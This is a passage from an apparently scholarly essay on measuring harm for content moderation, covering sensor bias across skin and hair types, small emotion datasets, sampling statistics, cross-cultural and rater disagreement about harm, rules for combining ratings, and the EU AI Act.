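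EEG electrodes have to sit close to the scalp, usually with gel or salt water to improve contact. Thick, tightly curled hair can push them away, and braids, locs, extensions and wigs can block them altogether. Some laboratories turn away volunteers with such hair or ask them to undo an expensive hairstyle that took hours. Other people don't sign up because they know what the gel does to their hair. In 2020 Arnelle Etienne and colleagues showed that the equipment's design is partly responsible. They braided hair into cornrows that exposed the right parts of the scalp, and built electrodes that clip between the braids. These made better electrical contact than standard electrodes.

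fNIRS recordings depend on light passing through the scalp, so dark hair and dark skin can both weaken the signal. Jasmine Kwasa and colleagues reviewed fNIRS papers in 2023 and found that few reported participants' race, hair or skin type. Eye trackers have their own failures. In a 2014 study by Pieter Blignaut and Daniël Wium, tracking was less accurate for Asian participants than for Black or white ones, which is a concern because gaze was among the more useful signals in the meme experiment.

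Evidence on whether optical pulse sensors are less accurate on darker skin is mixed. Most of these sensors shine green light into the skin and measure how much returns as blood flows past. Melanin absorbs some of that light, so darker skin should give a weaker signal. In 2017, Anna Shcherbina and colleagues tested seven wrist devices on 60 people and found larger heart rate errors for people with darker skin. In 2020, Brinnae Bent and colleagues tested six devices on 53 people and found that errors were about 30% higher during activity than at rest but did not differ significantly between skin tones. However, their study had only about nine people in each of its six skin tone categories.

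A 2023 review by Daniel Koerber and colleagues covered ten studies, four of which found that the devices were less accurate for darker skin. Another found no difference in accuracy, but the devices recorded fewer data points for people with darker skin. A program that discards recordings with too many gaps would exclude these people more often, even though their readings were just as accurate. A weaker signal may also affect some measures more than others. A device can time heartbeats from a faint pulse wave, but McDuff and Kapoor trained their car on the size of the wave, which is easier to distort.

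Excluding people who take medicines could remove far more volunteers than hair or skin tone does, at least among older people. In a national survey from 2015 and 2016, about 46% of Americans, and 85% of those aged 60 or over, had taken a prescription drug in the previous month. A study that excluded all of them would represent older Americans with the healthiest 15% or so. Even the large pooled analysis by Siegel and colleagues left out clinical samples, so it can't show how people with a diagnosis react.

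### The people in the emotion datasets

Most teams that write emotion-recognition software download recordings that others have published instead of recruiting their own participants, so a few small groups of volunteers supply a large share of the field's evidence.

For DEAP, one of the most widely used datasets, Sander Koelstra and colleagues recorded 32 healthy people in the Netherlands and Switzerland watching music videos. For WESAD, which covers stress and amusement, Philip Schmidt and colleagues recruited graduate students and excluded anyone who was pregnant, smoked heavily, or had a mental disorder or a chronic or cardiovascular disease. In MAHNOB-HCI and DREAMER, people watched film clips. SEED recorded Chinese volunteers watching Chinese films in three sessions each.

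| Dataset | Year | People | Women | Ages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEAP | 2012 | 32 | 16 | 19–37 |
| MAHNOB-HCI | 2012 | 27 | 16 | 19–40 |
| SEED | 2015 | 15 | 8 | Average 23 |
| DREAMER | 2018 | 23 | 9 | 22–33 |
| WESAD | 2018 | 15 | 3 | Average 27.5 |

A program that performed well on all five datasets would have been shown to work on 112 people, none of them over 40. The papers that introduced DEAP and WESAD give the volunteers' ages and sexes but not their skin tones or ethnicities, so nobody can use those descriptions to test whether software trained on the recordings works equally well for people of different skin tones or ethnicities.

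Schmidt and colleagues tested their programs on people whose data had not been used in training. They trained on 14 volunteers, tested on the fifteenth, and repeated this for each person. The meme study lacked this kind of test, which shows whether a program transfers from some healthy graduate students to another healthy graduate student. Three of the volunteers were women, so each woman's results came from a program trained on two women and twelve men.

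### The arithmetic of missed groups

Suppose a group makes up 10% of the population and researchers choose people at random. Each person chosen has a 0.9 probability of being outside the group, so a sample of n people includes no one from it with probability 0.9ⁿ. That probability is about 66% for the 4 drivers behind the simulated car, 19% for the 16 people in the meme study, and 7% for a sample of 25. If the group makes up 1% of the population, a sample of 25 has a 78% chance of including none of its members, and researchers would need 299 people for a 95% chance of including at least one.

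Real samples are usually worse than this because researchers did not draw the volunteers at random from the population. A laboratory that recruits only on a campus will almost always miss 75-year-olds, however many students it pays.

Sensor failures also make it more likely that a study will have no usable data from a group. If a sensor works for 70% of a group that makes up 10% of the population, a random recruit has a 7% chance of being a member with usable data. The chance that 16 recruits include no such member is 0.93¹⁶, or about 31%, compared with 19% if the sensor worked for everyone in the group.

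Including one member of a group is better than including none, because that person may reveal a problem nobody had thought of, such as a headset that doesn't fit. But one person can't show how the group reacts. Suppose an insult raises members' pulses by different amounts, with a standard deviation of 6 beats a minute. If the only member in the sample shows a rise of 4 beats, the 95% confidence interval for the group's average runs from about −8 to 16, even with a perfect sensor. The researchers would also have to get the figure of 6 from other data, since one person can't show how much members differ. Just over half of random samples of 16 people contain no more than one member of a group that makes up 10% of the population.

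Researchers with few volunteers often collect many recordings from each. The meme study had nearly a thousand per viewer. This averages out the noise within each person, but not the differences between people. With n people and k recordings from each, the variance of the overall average is:

variance = (variance between people) / n + (variance within a person) / (n × k)

As k grows, the second term shrinks towards zero and the first doesn't change. If the standard deviation is 6 beats between people and 12 within a person, the uncertainty works out as follows:

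| People | Recordings per person | Total recordings | Standard error (beats a minute) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 | 16 | 3.4 |
| 16 | 1,000 | 16,000 | 1.5 |
| 160 | 10 | 1,600 | 0.6 |

The third design uses a tenth as many recordings as the second but gives a much more precise answer. In this example, 16,000 recordings from 16 people give about as precise an answer as single recordings from 80 different people. Long sessions are still useful for learning how one person reacts to many memes, or for calibrating a device that only that person will use.

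### A sample that could test generalisation

Researchers would first have to name the population the measure is for and the groups within it that might react differently. Culture, age, medication and autism are obvious ways to define these groups, given how much the earlier comparisons varied. Researchers would then recruit enough people from each group to estimate its reactions separately. In the pulse example, estimating a group's average to within 2 beats takes about 35 members. If the group makes up 10% of the population, a random sample would need around 350 people to include that many, so recruiting from the group deliberately requires fewer participants. Researchers can then give its members less weight when calculating the population average.

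Studies need many more people to detect small differences between groups. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 0.67 standard deviations, like the one between older and younger listeners, a study needs about 35 people in each group. For a gap of 0.25, like the one in depressed people's reactions to unpleasant material, it needs about 250. Failing to find a difference doesn't show that a measure generalises, because a small study will usually miss a difference that exists. To show that two groups differ by less than 0.25 standard deviations, a study needs about 275 people in each, even if the true difference is zero.

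Few laboratories can recruit from many different groups alone, and studying every combination of age, culture and diagnosis would be impossible. Choosing a few very different groups is more informative than adding samples from another dozen universities. Researchers in the cognitive science of religion have recruited more widely than most psychologists. *Go WILD, Not WEIRD* reports that 7% of the studies in four of that field's journals came from Africa, compared with less than 1% in six leading psychology journals.

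The recruits within each group also need to be typical of it, so researchers should recruit beyond universities and not exclude everyone who takes prescription medication. For each group, they should publish how many people they turned away, how many recordings failed, and why. If a sensor doesn't work for some people, the researchers could offer them a different one, but they would have to show that the two give comparable readings.

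For the final test, a team should train a program on everyone except one group, such as the over-60s, test it on that group, and repeat this for each of the other groups. As with software that reads faces, the team would also need evidence of what people in each group experienced that doesn't come from the sensor.

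## What different groups say is harmful, and ways to combine their answers

The simplest way to find out what people consider harmful is to ask them. Unlike pulse measurements, their answers can also show whether they mean the same thing by "harm".

### Disgusting acts without a victim

Haidt, Koller and Dias (1993), in *Affect, Culture, and Morality, or Is It Wrong to Eat Your Dog?*, interviewed 360 people in three cities: Recife, in a poor region of north-eastern Brazil; Porto Alegre, in the wealthier south; and Philadelphia. In each city they interviewed 30 adults aged 19 to 26 and 30 children aged 10 to 12 from each of two socioeconomic levels, higher and lower. The adults of higher status were university students.

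The researchers wrote stories meant to offend people without describing any harm. A woman cuts up her national flag and cleans her bathroom with the pieces. A son promises his dying mother that he will visit her grave every week, but doesn't. A family eats its dog after a car kills it. A brother and sister kiss passionately in secret. Adults also heard about a man who has sex with a dead chicken before cooking and eating it. After each story, the interviewers asked whether the act hurt anyone, whether seeing it would bother the listener, whether anyone should stop or punish the person, and whether it would be wrong in a country where people often did it.

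This is the average percentage of stories for which people wanted someone to stop or punish the act:

| City | Poorer adults | Better-off adults | Poorer children | Better-off children |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recife | 63% | 35% | 97% | 85% |
| Porto Alegre | 57% | 34% | 58% | 42% |
| Philadelphia | 63% | 19% | 69% | 34% |

Among adults, answers differed more by class than by country. Students in all three cities answered more like one another than like poorer people in their own city. Among children, answers differed by city as well as by class. Children also wanted more punishment than adults did, although they named a victim about as often (in 39% of cases, against 38% for adults).

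Disagreement about harm doesn't explain the differences between adults. The six adult groups named a victim in 28% to 51% of cases, with no significant effect of city or class. The victim was often the person who had done the act. Haidt and colleagues also found that when respondents said an act hurt nobody but would bother them, poorer adults in Recife wanted someone to intervene in 65% of cases, compared with 16% for the Philadelphia students.

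Those students are a difficult case for anyone who treats a reaction as a sign of harm. They said 65% of the stories would bother them, more than the students in Recife (50%) or Porto Alegre (44%), yet they were the least willing to stop anyone. Using their discomfort to measure harm would have meant condemning acts that they thought people should be free to do.

The groups differed in more than class. In Philadelphia all the poorer participants were Black and all the better-off ones were white, though the class gap in answers also appeared in Porto Alegre, where everyone was white. Recruitment also differed between the groups. In Porto Alegre the poorer adults were maids, gardeners and other workers in the homes of participating students, and they may have been reluctant to sound permissive about incest in front of a student interviewer.

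Haidt and colleagues also concluded that in the more condemning groups, being bothered by a story predicted moral judgement better than seeing a victim in it. Whether people were bothered matched whether they called the act universally wrong in 70% of cases, compared with 56% for whether they saw a victim. But some answers would match by chance. These groups were bothered by roughly two-thirds of the stories, named a victim in about 40% and called the act universally wrong in about three-quarters. At those rates, unrelated answers would match in about 59% of cases for being bothered and about 45% for seeing a victim. This 14-point gap is the same size as the one the researchers found, so the comparison is weak evidence about why people condemn an act.

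Schein, Ritter and Gray defend the importance of harm in *Harm Mediates the Disgust-Immorality Link*. In three studies, people condemned disgusting acts largely to the extent that they saw them as harmful, even when the acts were supposed to be harmless. Accounting for perceived harm often removed the link between disgust and condemnation. However, it is uncertain whether perceived harm leads to condemnation, because someone who already condemns an act may look for a victim afterwards. One child in the Brazilian and American interviews may have done this when saying that the flag might clog the drain.

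Bodily disgust on its own seems to have little effect on moral judgement. In 2011 Kendall Eskine, Natalie Kacinik and Jesse Prinz, whose theory treats moral judgements as emotions, reported that a bitter drink made people judge wrongdoing more harshly. *Reexamining the effect of gustatory disgust on moral judgment* describes several laboratories' attempt to repeat the experiment. People given a bitter drink judged more harshly than people given a control drink, but no more harshly than people given a sweet one, and the overall results gave little or no support to the original claim.

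Some people call an act "harmful" because it hurt somebody, but the interviews suggest that others use the word for acts they condemn. A designer can't tell these answers apart unless the survey asks who was hurt and how.

### How much raters disagree, and why

Companies that build chatbots and content filters also ask people what is harmful, usually by paying raters to label examples. For years they mostly kept only the majority label. More recent projects keep every rating, along with information about the rater.

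An early example is the dataset DICES (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, *DICES Dataset*, 2023). In its more balanced half, 123 Americans judged the safety of the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. The researchers removed 19 raters for careless work. Of the 36,400 overall ratings from the other 104, about 60% were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure". *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (Xu, Derricks and colleagues, 2025) reports agreement of 0.24 in these data, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and found that demographic information did little to predict the ratings.

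For *D3CODE*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) recruited 4,309 people from 21 countries in eight regions to rate how offensive 4,554 online comments were. Each person rated 40 comments. People from the same region agreed with one another only slightly more than with people from other regions. Agreement ranged from 0.09 to 0.14 within regions, and from 0.09 to 0.11 between one region and the others. This suggests that regional culture did not cause most of the disagreement.

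Those figures probably exaggerate disagreement in ordinary life, because the researchers chose many comments that had divided earlier raters. All the comments were in English, yet people in North America, Oceania and Western Europe were more likely than people elsewhere to say they didn't understand a comment. Raters in other regions may have understood more, or they may have been less willing to admit confusion after describing themselves as fluent.

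In *PLURIHARMS*, the most detailed of these projects, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 Americans to rate the same 150 requests to an AI assistant, which produced 15,000 ratings. Raters imagined that the assistant would give a helpful and accurate answer, then scored the potential harm from 0 to 100. A question about the weather in Seattle marked the bottom of the scale, and a question about how to traffic children across borders marked the top.

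The researchers wanted requests that people would disagree about, so they had a language model write 11 versions of each of 5,692 starting requests, ranging from innocent to plainly dangerous. A program then picked 150 of these, favouring the middle of the range. One was a question about which objects people most often use to harm themselves, according to academic research. A student, a nurse or a person in crisis might send it, so raters had good reason to differ. They differed much less over a few extra requests that the team added as a check, where the average rating was 92 for the clearly harmful ones and 7 for the clearly benign ones.

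Li and colleagues then tested how much of the variation in ratings various facts could explain:

| Facts used to explain the ratings | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|
| Raters' demographic and psychological traits | 2.3% |
| Those traits and their combinations | 6.9% |
| Features of the request, such as a risk to children | 27.3% |

Harm ratings were higher among people who had experienced more online abuse or used social media more often, and lower among men, liberals and people with more education. Race, religion, income and sexual orientation did not predict ratings on their own, but some of them affected ratings of particular topics, such as risks to children. Raters considered physical and immediate dangers more harmful than psychological or social ones, which matters for a system meant to detect insults or sexist jokes.

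Most of the variation remains unexplained. Some of it must come from features of the requests that the researchers didn't measure, some from lasting differences between individuals, and some from carelessness or passing mood. Nobody can use these data to separate the lasting differences from carelessness or mood, because each person rated each request only once.

A second test suggests that lasting individual differences are substantial. The team asked a language model, GPT-4.1, to predict each person's ratings of 50 of the requests. With no ratings to learn from, its predictions were wrong by 26.3 points on average. Giving it the group's average ratings of the other 100 requests reduced the error only to 25.4, while giving it the person's own ratings of them reduced it to 19.6. GPT-5 gave nearly the same results. However, part of the improvement may come from learning how each person uses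 the scale. If one rater never goes above 60 and another often chooses 100, their numbers will differ even when they agree about what is dangerous.

### Small group differences that still change verdicts

Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, searched 1,062 records for datasets that gave both raters' demographics and where they came from. Only eight qualified, including DICES and D3CODE. The basic model that the team fitted to them can be written as:

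rating = overall average + rater's strictness + item's severity + leftover variation

The researchers then tested how much of the variation in strictness could be explained by facts about the raters. Age, gender and, where recorded, ethnicity explained about 5% on average, and so did cultural background. If strictness had a standard deviation of 10 points across raters, removing 5% of the variance would reduce it only to about 9.7, so knowing a rater's culture helps very little in predicting how strict he or she will be.

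*Who and What?* (Maurer, Linde and Lapesa, 2026) suggests that group differences are even weaker. In two datasets on hate speech and offensive language, no rater characteristic had a clear effect of its own once the model accounted for how strict each rater was. The model shrinks small, uncertain effects towards zero, so it could have missed modest ones. Some effects appeared only for certain texts. In one dataset, for example, hateful words affected older people's ratings more. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026) also reports mostly weak links between demographics and the labels people gave to posts about American elections, with political ideology mattering most.

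A small average effect can still change the labels of particular items. Saakyan and colleagues estimate that about 10% of the items in their datasets are likely to be labeled "safe" unless enough raters from the relevant cultures take part. When D3CODE's ratings were combined by region, one comment complaining about transgender athletes and students was offensive in four regions, including North America and Latin America, and not offensive in the other four, including Western Europe and sub-Saharan Africa. A company that hired raters from only one region would not have seen this disagreement.

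### What ratings add, and where they fail

Raters can say whether an image harms them or other people, a distinction that a skin sensor could not record. For example, someone may find a racist picture harmful to others without feeling hurt by it. In *Just a strange pic* (2025), a study of AI-generated images, people scored harm to themselves and harm to others separately. They agreed with each other more about harm to others, and women gave higher scores than men for both kinds of harm.

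Ratings can also cover harms that nobody feels. A person who has read about asbestos can calmly rate it as harmful. Surveys can include many people whom sensor studies leave out, and researchers can use them to ask whether a website should remove a meme or only put a warning on it, a question that recordings of bodily reactions can't answer.

But people can hide their opinions in a survey, such as the employee who plays down a manager's insult. They may also, like the widows near Calcutta, fail to report harms they have come to expect.

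Quality checks can remove people with sincere but unusual opinions along with careless raters. Among other things, the DICES team looked for raters who worked suspiciously fast or gave every conversation the same label. These are often signs of inattention, but someone who sincerely thought that words alone couldn't be unsafe would also have given every conversation the same label.

### Ten people and one joke

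A designer who has ratings or bodily readings needs a rule to turn them into a verdict. Suppose ten people score a joke about deaf people from 0 (harmless) to 1 (extremely harmful), and scores of 0.5 or more count as harmful. Nine of them can hear, and each gives it 0.1. The tenth is deaf and gives it 0.9.

The mean is (9 × 0.1 + 0.9) / 10 = 0.18. For some of the other rules, the table assumes that other deaf people would react as she does and that deaf people make up 5% of the population.

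| Rule | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.18 | Harmless |
| Majority | 1 of 10 says harmful | Harmless |
| Highest reaction | 0.9 | Harmful |
| Most affected group | 0.9 | Harmful |
| Stratified panel, weighted by population | 0.14 | Harmless |
| Chosen jury of 12 with 3 deaf members | 0.30 | Harmless |
| Chosen jury of 12 with 8 deaf members | 0.63 | Harmful |
| Personal calibration | 0.1 for nine people, 0.9 for one | Harmful for one |

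The mean reflects how strongly every person reacts, and random errors tend to cancel out as the panel grows. But it hides how the harm is spread across people. If ten people each scored a joke 0.18, none of them would be badly hurt, yet their mean would be the same as for these ten. The mean also treats one person's 0.9 as three times another's 0.3. That comparison may be meaningless for pulse readings scaled from 0 to 1 separately for each person, as in the simulated car.

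A majority vote needs less precise scores because it counts only whether each person's score is above or below the threshold. One careless or dishonest rater can rarely change the outcome. But a group that makes up a tenth of the panel will lose every vote in which the others disagree with it, however severe the harm. In 30% of the DICES conversations, the crowd's majority chose "safe" when safety experts chose "unsafe", while the reverse happened in only 4%. The experts worked for the company that wrote the rating guidelines, so this doesn't prove that the crowd was wrong.

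Under the highest-reaction rule, one strong response is enough to condemn the material. That makes sense when missing a harm would be much worse than a false alarm, as when one person in a drug trial develops a dangerous rash. But the rule gets stricter as the panel grows, even if the material stays the same. If each person has a 2% chance of giving a harmless joke a high score by mistake, a panel of ten will wrongly condemn it 18% of the time, and a panel of 100 will do so 87% of the time. Adding people to make the panel more diverse would therefore lead the system to condemn more material.

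The rule also gives the most reactive person a veto. Anyone answering a questionnaire can use that veto by exaggerating, while with sensors it goes to whoever's body reacts most, who might be Mill's religious bigot or the veteran watching fireworks. Letting a single high score start a review, rather than decide the outcome, would avoid much of this problem. A reviewer could ask the deaf rater what is wrong with the joke, and her explanation might persuade the other nine.

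The people a joke is about often know things that others don't, such as how schoolchildren use it to torment a deaf classmate. They also bear most of the consequences. Those are good reasons to let the most affected group decide. However, someone first has to determine which group that is, and people may disagree. For example, a joke about a deaf Muslim woman affects at least three groups. Members of one group also disagree among themselves, so the designer still needs a rule for combining their answers.

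Letting the targeted group decide what counts as toxic can make the standard stricter or looser. *ModelCitizens* (2025) compared toxicity ratings from members of targeted groups with ratings from outsiders. Outsiders gave lower ratings to content about Asian people but higher ones to content about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women. If outsiders set the standard for these last three groups, they could remove jokes and slang that members use with one another and don't find toxic.

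A stratified panel includes planned numbers of people from different groups. This avoids hiring raters from only one region, and it would help with the culturally sensitive items that Saakyan and colleagues identified. But reaching a verdict still requires a rule for combining the panel's answers, such as a mean or a majority. Weighting deaf people by their share of the population lowers the joke's score from 0.18 to 0.14, because the original panel happened to include more deaf people than a typical sample would. Giving deaf and hearing people equal weight would instead raise the score to 0.5, leading to a different verdict even though both panels are stratified.

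In 2022 Mitchell Gordon and colleagues proposed jury learning, in which a designer specifies who should sit on a jury and a program trained on many individuals' past ratings predicts how such people would vote. Anyone can see the designer's choice and argue with it, whereas in an ordinary dataset a similar choice is hidden in how the raters were recruited. But whoever picks the jury can largely determine the verdict, as the two juries in the table show. The jurors' votes are also predictions, and Saakyan and colleagues found that current language models don't reliably reproduce the judgements of people from different cultures.

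Personal calibration works without a common verdict by hiding the joke from the deaf viewer and showing it to the others. PluriHarms suggests that personal calibration can predict people's judgements much better than an average does. It works well for choosing what one adult sees, but it is much less useful when the harm reaches people through others. Hiding a joke from a deaf boy doesn't stop his classmates from repeating it to him, and a school still needs one policy on whether pupils may post it. Personal calibration also requires many ratings or recordings from each person, which some people will reasonably refuse to provide.

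More data won't determine which rule is right, because the rules give different results for the joke even though all ten people's answers are known. Replacing the ten with ideal observers would help only if those observers agreed. The organisers of EXIST 2026 avoid part of the problem by asking programs to predict how raters' votes split, which preserves the disagreement. But a website that has to keep or remove a meme must still choose a rule.

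### Consent and the law

Volunteers who agree to have their pulses recorded in a laboratory can't consent on behalf of the people whose jokes, pictures or messages a system will later judge by those recordings. The volunteers may not know that their recordings will be used this way, since a consent form for a study of emotions needn't mention content moderation. A volunteer might be happy to help researchers understand sexism but object to a company using her heartbeat to decide which posts to delete.

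The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, has special rules for emotion recognition systems, which it defines as AI systems that infer people's emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as facial movements or heart rate. The Act does not count pain or tiredness as emotions, and software that only detects a smile falls outside the definition unless someone uses it to infer how the person feels.

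Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans AI systems that infer emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The Act's recitals explain the reasons for its rules. The recital on this ban notes that people express emotions differently across cultures and situations, and that even one person's expressions vary. It lists the technology's main shortcomings as limited reliability, lack of specificity and limited generalisability, which correspond to three of the four conditions that Barrett and colleagues set for reading emotions from faces. The same shortcomings apply outside work and school, but the recital adds that employers and schools have power over the people they monitor.

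Outside workplaces and education, the Act generally allows emotion recognition but classes it as high-risk. Developers must meet several requirements, including ones on data quality, documentation and human oversight. Organisations that use such a system must also tell the people exposed to it, with some exceptions for criminal investigations.

The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, and the duty to inform people since 2 August 2026. The Act as passed in 2024 set the same August date for the high-risk requirements. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing those requirements, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as emotion recognition. That deadline may have changed, and developers can check it in the current consolidated text.

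Chavan, Cenaj and colleagues (2025), in *Feeling Machines*, think the Act is equipped to deal with emotional AI because it regulates systems according to their risk. Their view is fairly convincing when applied to people who wear the sensors or face the camera. An employer who recorded workers' pulses to infer which memes upset them would almost certainly break the ban.

The Act gives much less protection to people judged by a standard based on other people's bodily reactions. Suppose a university records 16 volunteers and trains a program to predict their reactions from a picture alone, as McDuff and Kapoor did with drivers. A social media company then uses the program to remove posts. The Act exempts AI systems developed and used only for scientific research, so it may not cover the recording stage, although data protection law still applies. The finished program uses no biometric data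 from the people who post or view the pictures and doesn't infer their emotions, so it probably isn't an emotion recognition system under the Act, even though it removes posts based on a few people's emotional reactions.

The Act's rules on data quality offer those users the most relevant protection. They require training data for a high-risk system to be sufficiently representative of the people the developer intends it to be used on. If that rule covered the filter, the company would have to explain why 16 volunteers could represent its users. But the Act's list of high-risk uses doesn't include ordinary content moderation. An employer who used the filter to monitor staff might fall under the list's employment heading.

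Another European law, the Digital Services Act, helps users more directly. When a platform removes a post, it generally has to tell the user why and whether it used automated tools. All but the smallest platforms must also let users complain, and can't leave the decision entirely to a machine. A user could, for example, argue that a deleted meme was satire. Neither rule requires the platform to disclose whose reactions trained the filter.

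A common standard isn't unfair just because people didn't individually consent to it. Drivers don't each consent to a speed limit, and a limit that applied only to volunteers would do little to protect anyone. But legislators can explain the limit, courts can review it, and voters can replace the people who set it. A company that takes its standard from a calibration population could offer similar accountability by publishing who was in the group, how it combined their reactions and which groups it left out.

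Individual rights also work poorly against errors that affect a whole group. Ifländer and colleagues argue that when a system keeps misreading one group's emotions, the group suffers an injustice beyond the separate mistakes, and its members may change what they express to avoid being misread. A deaf comedian whose jokes about deafness are repeatedly removed might win every complaint and still stop posting them. A regulator would need removal and complaint rates for different groups to detect that pattern, and no user can obtain those by appealing against one deletion.
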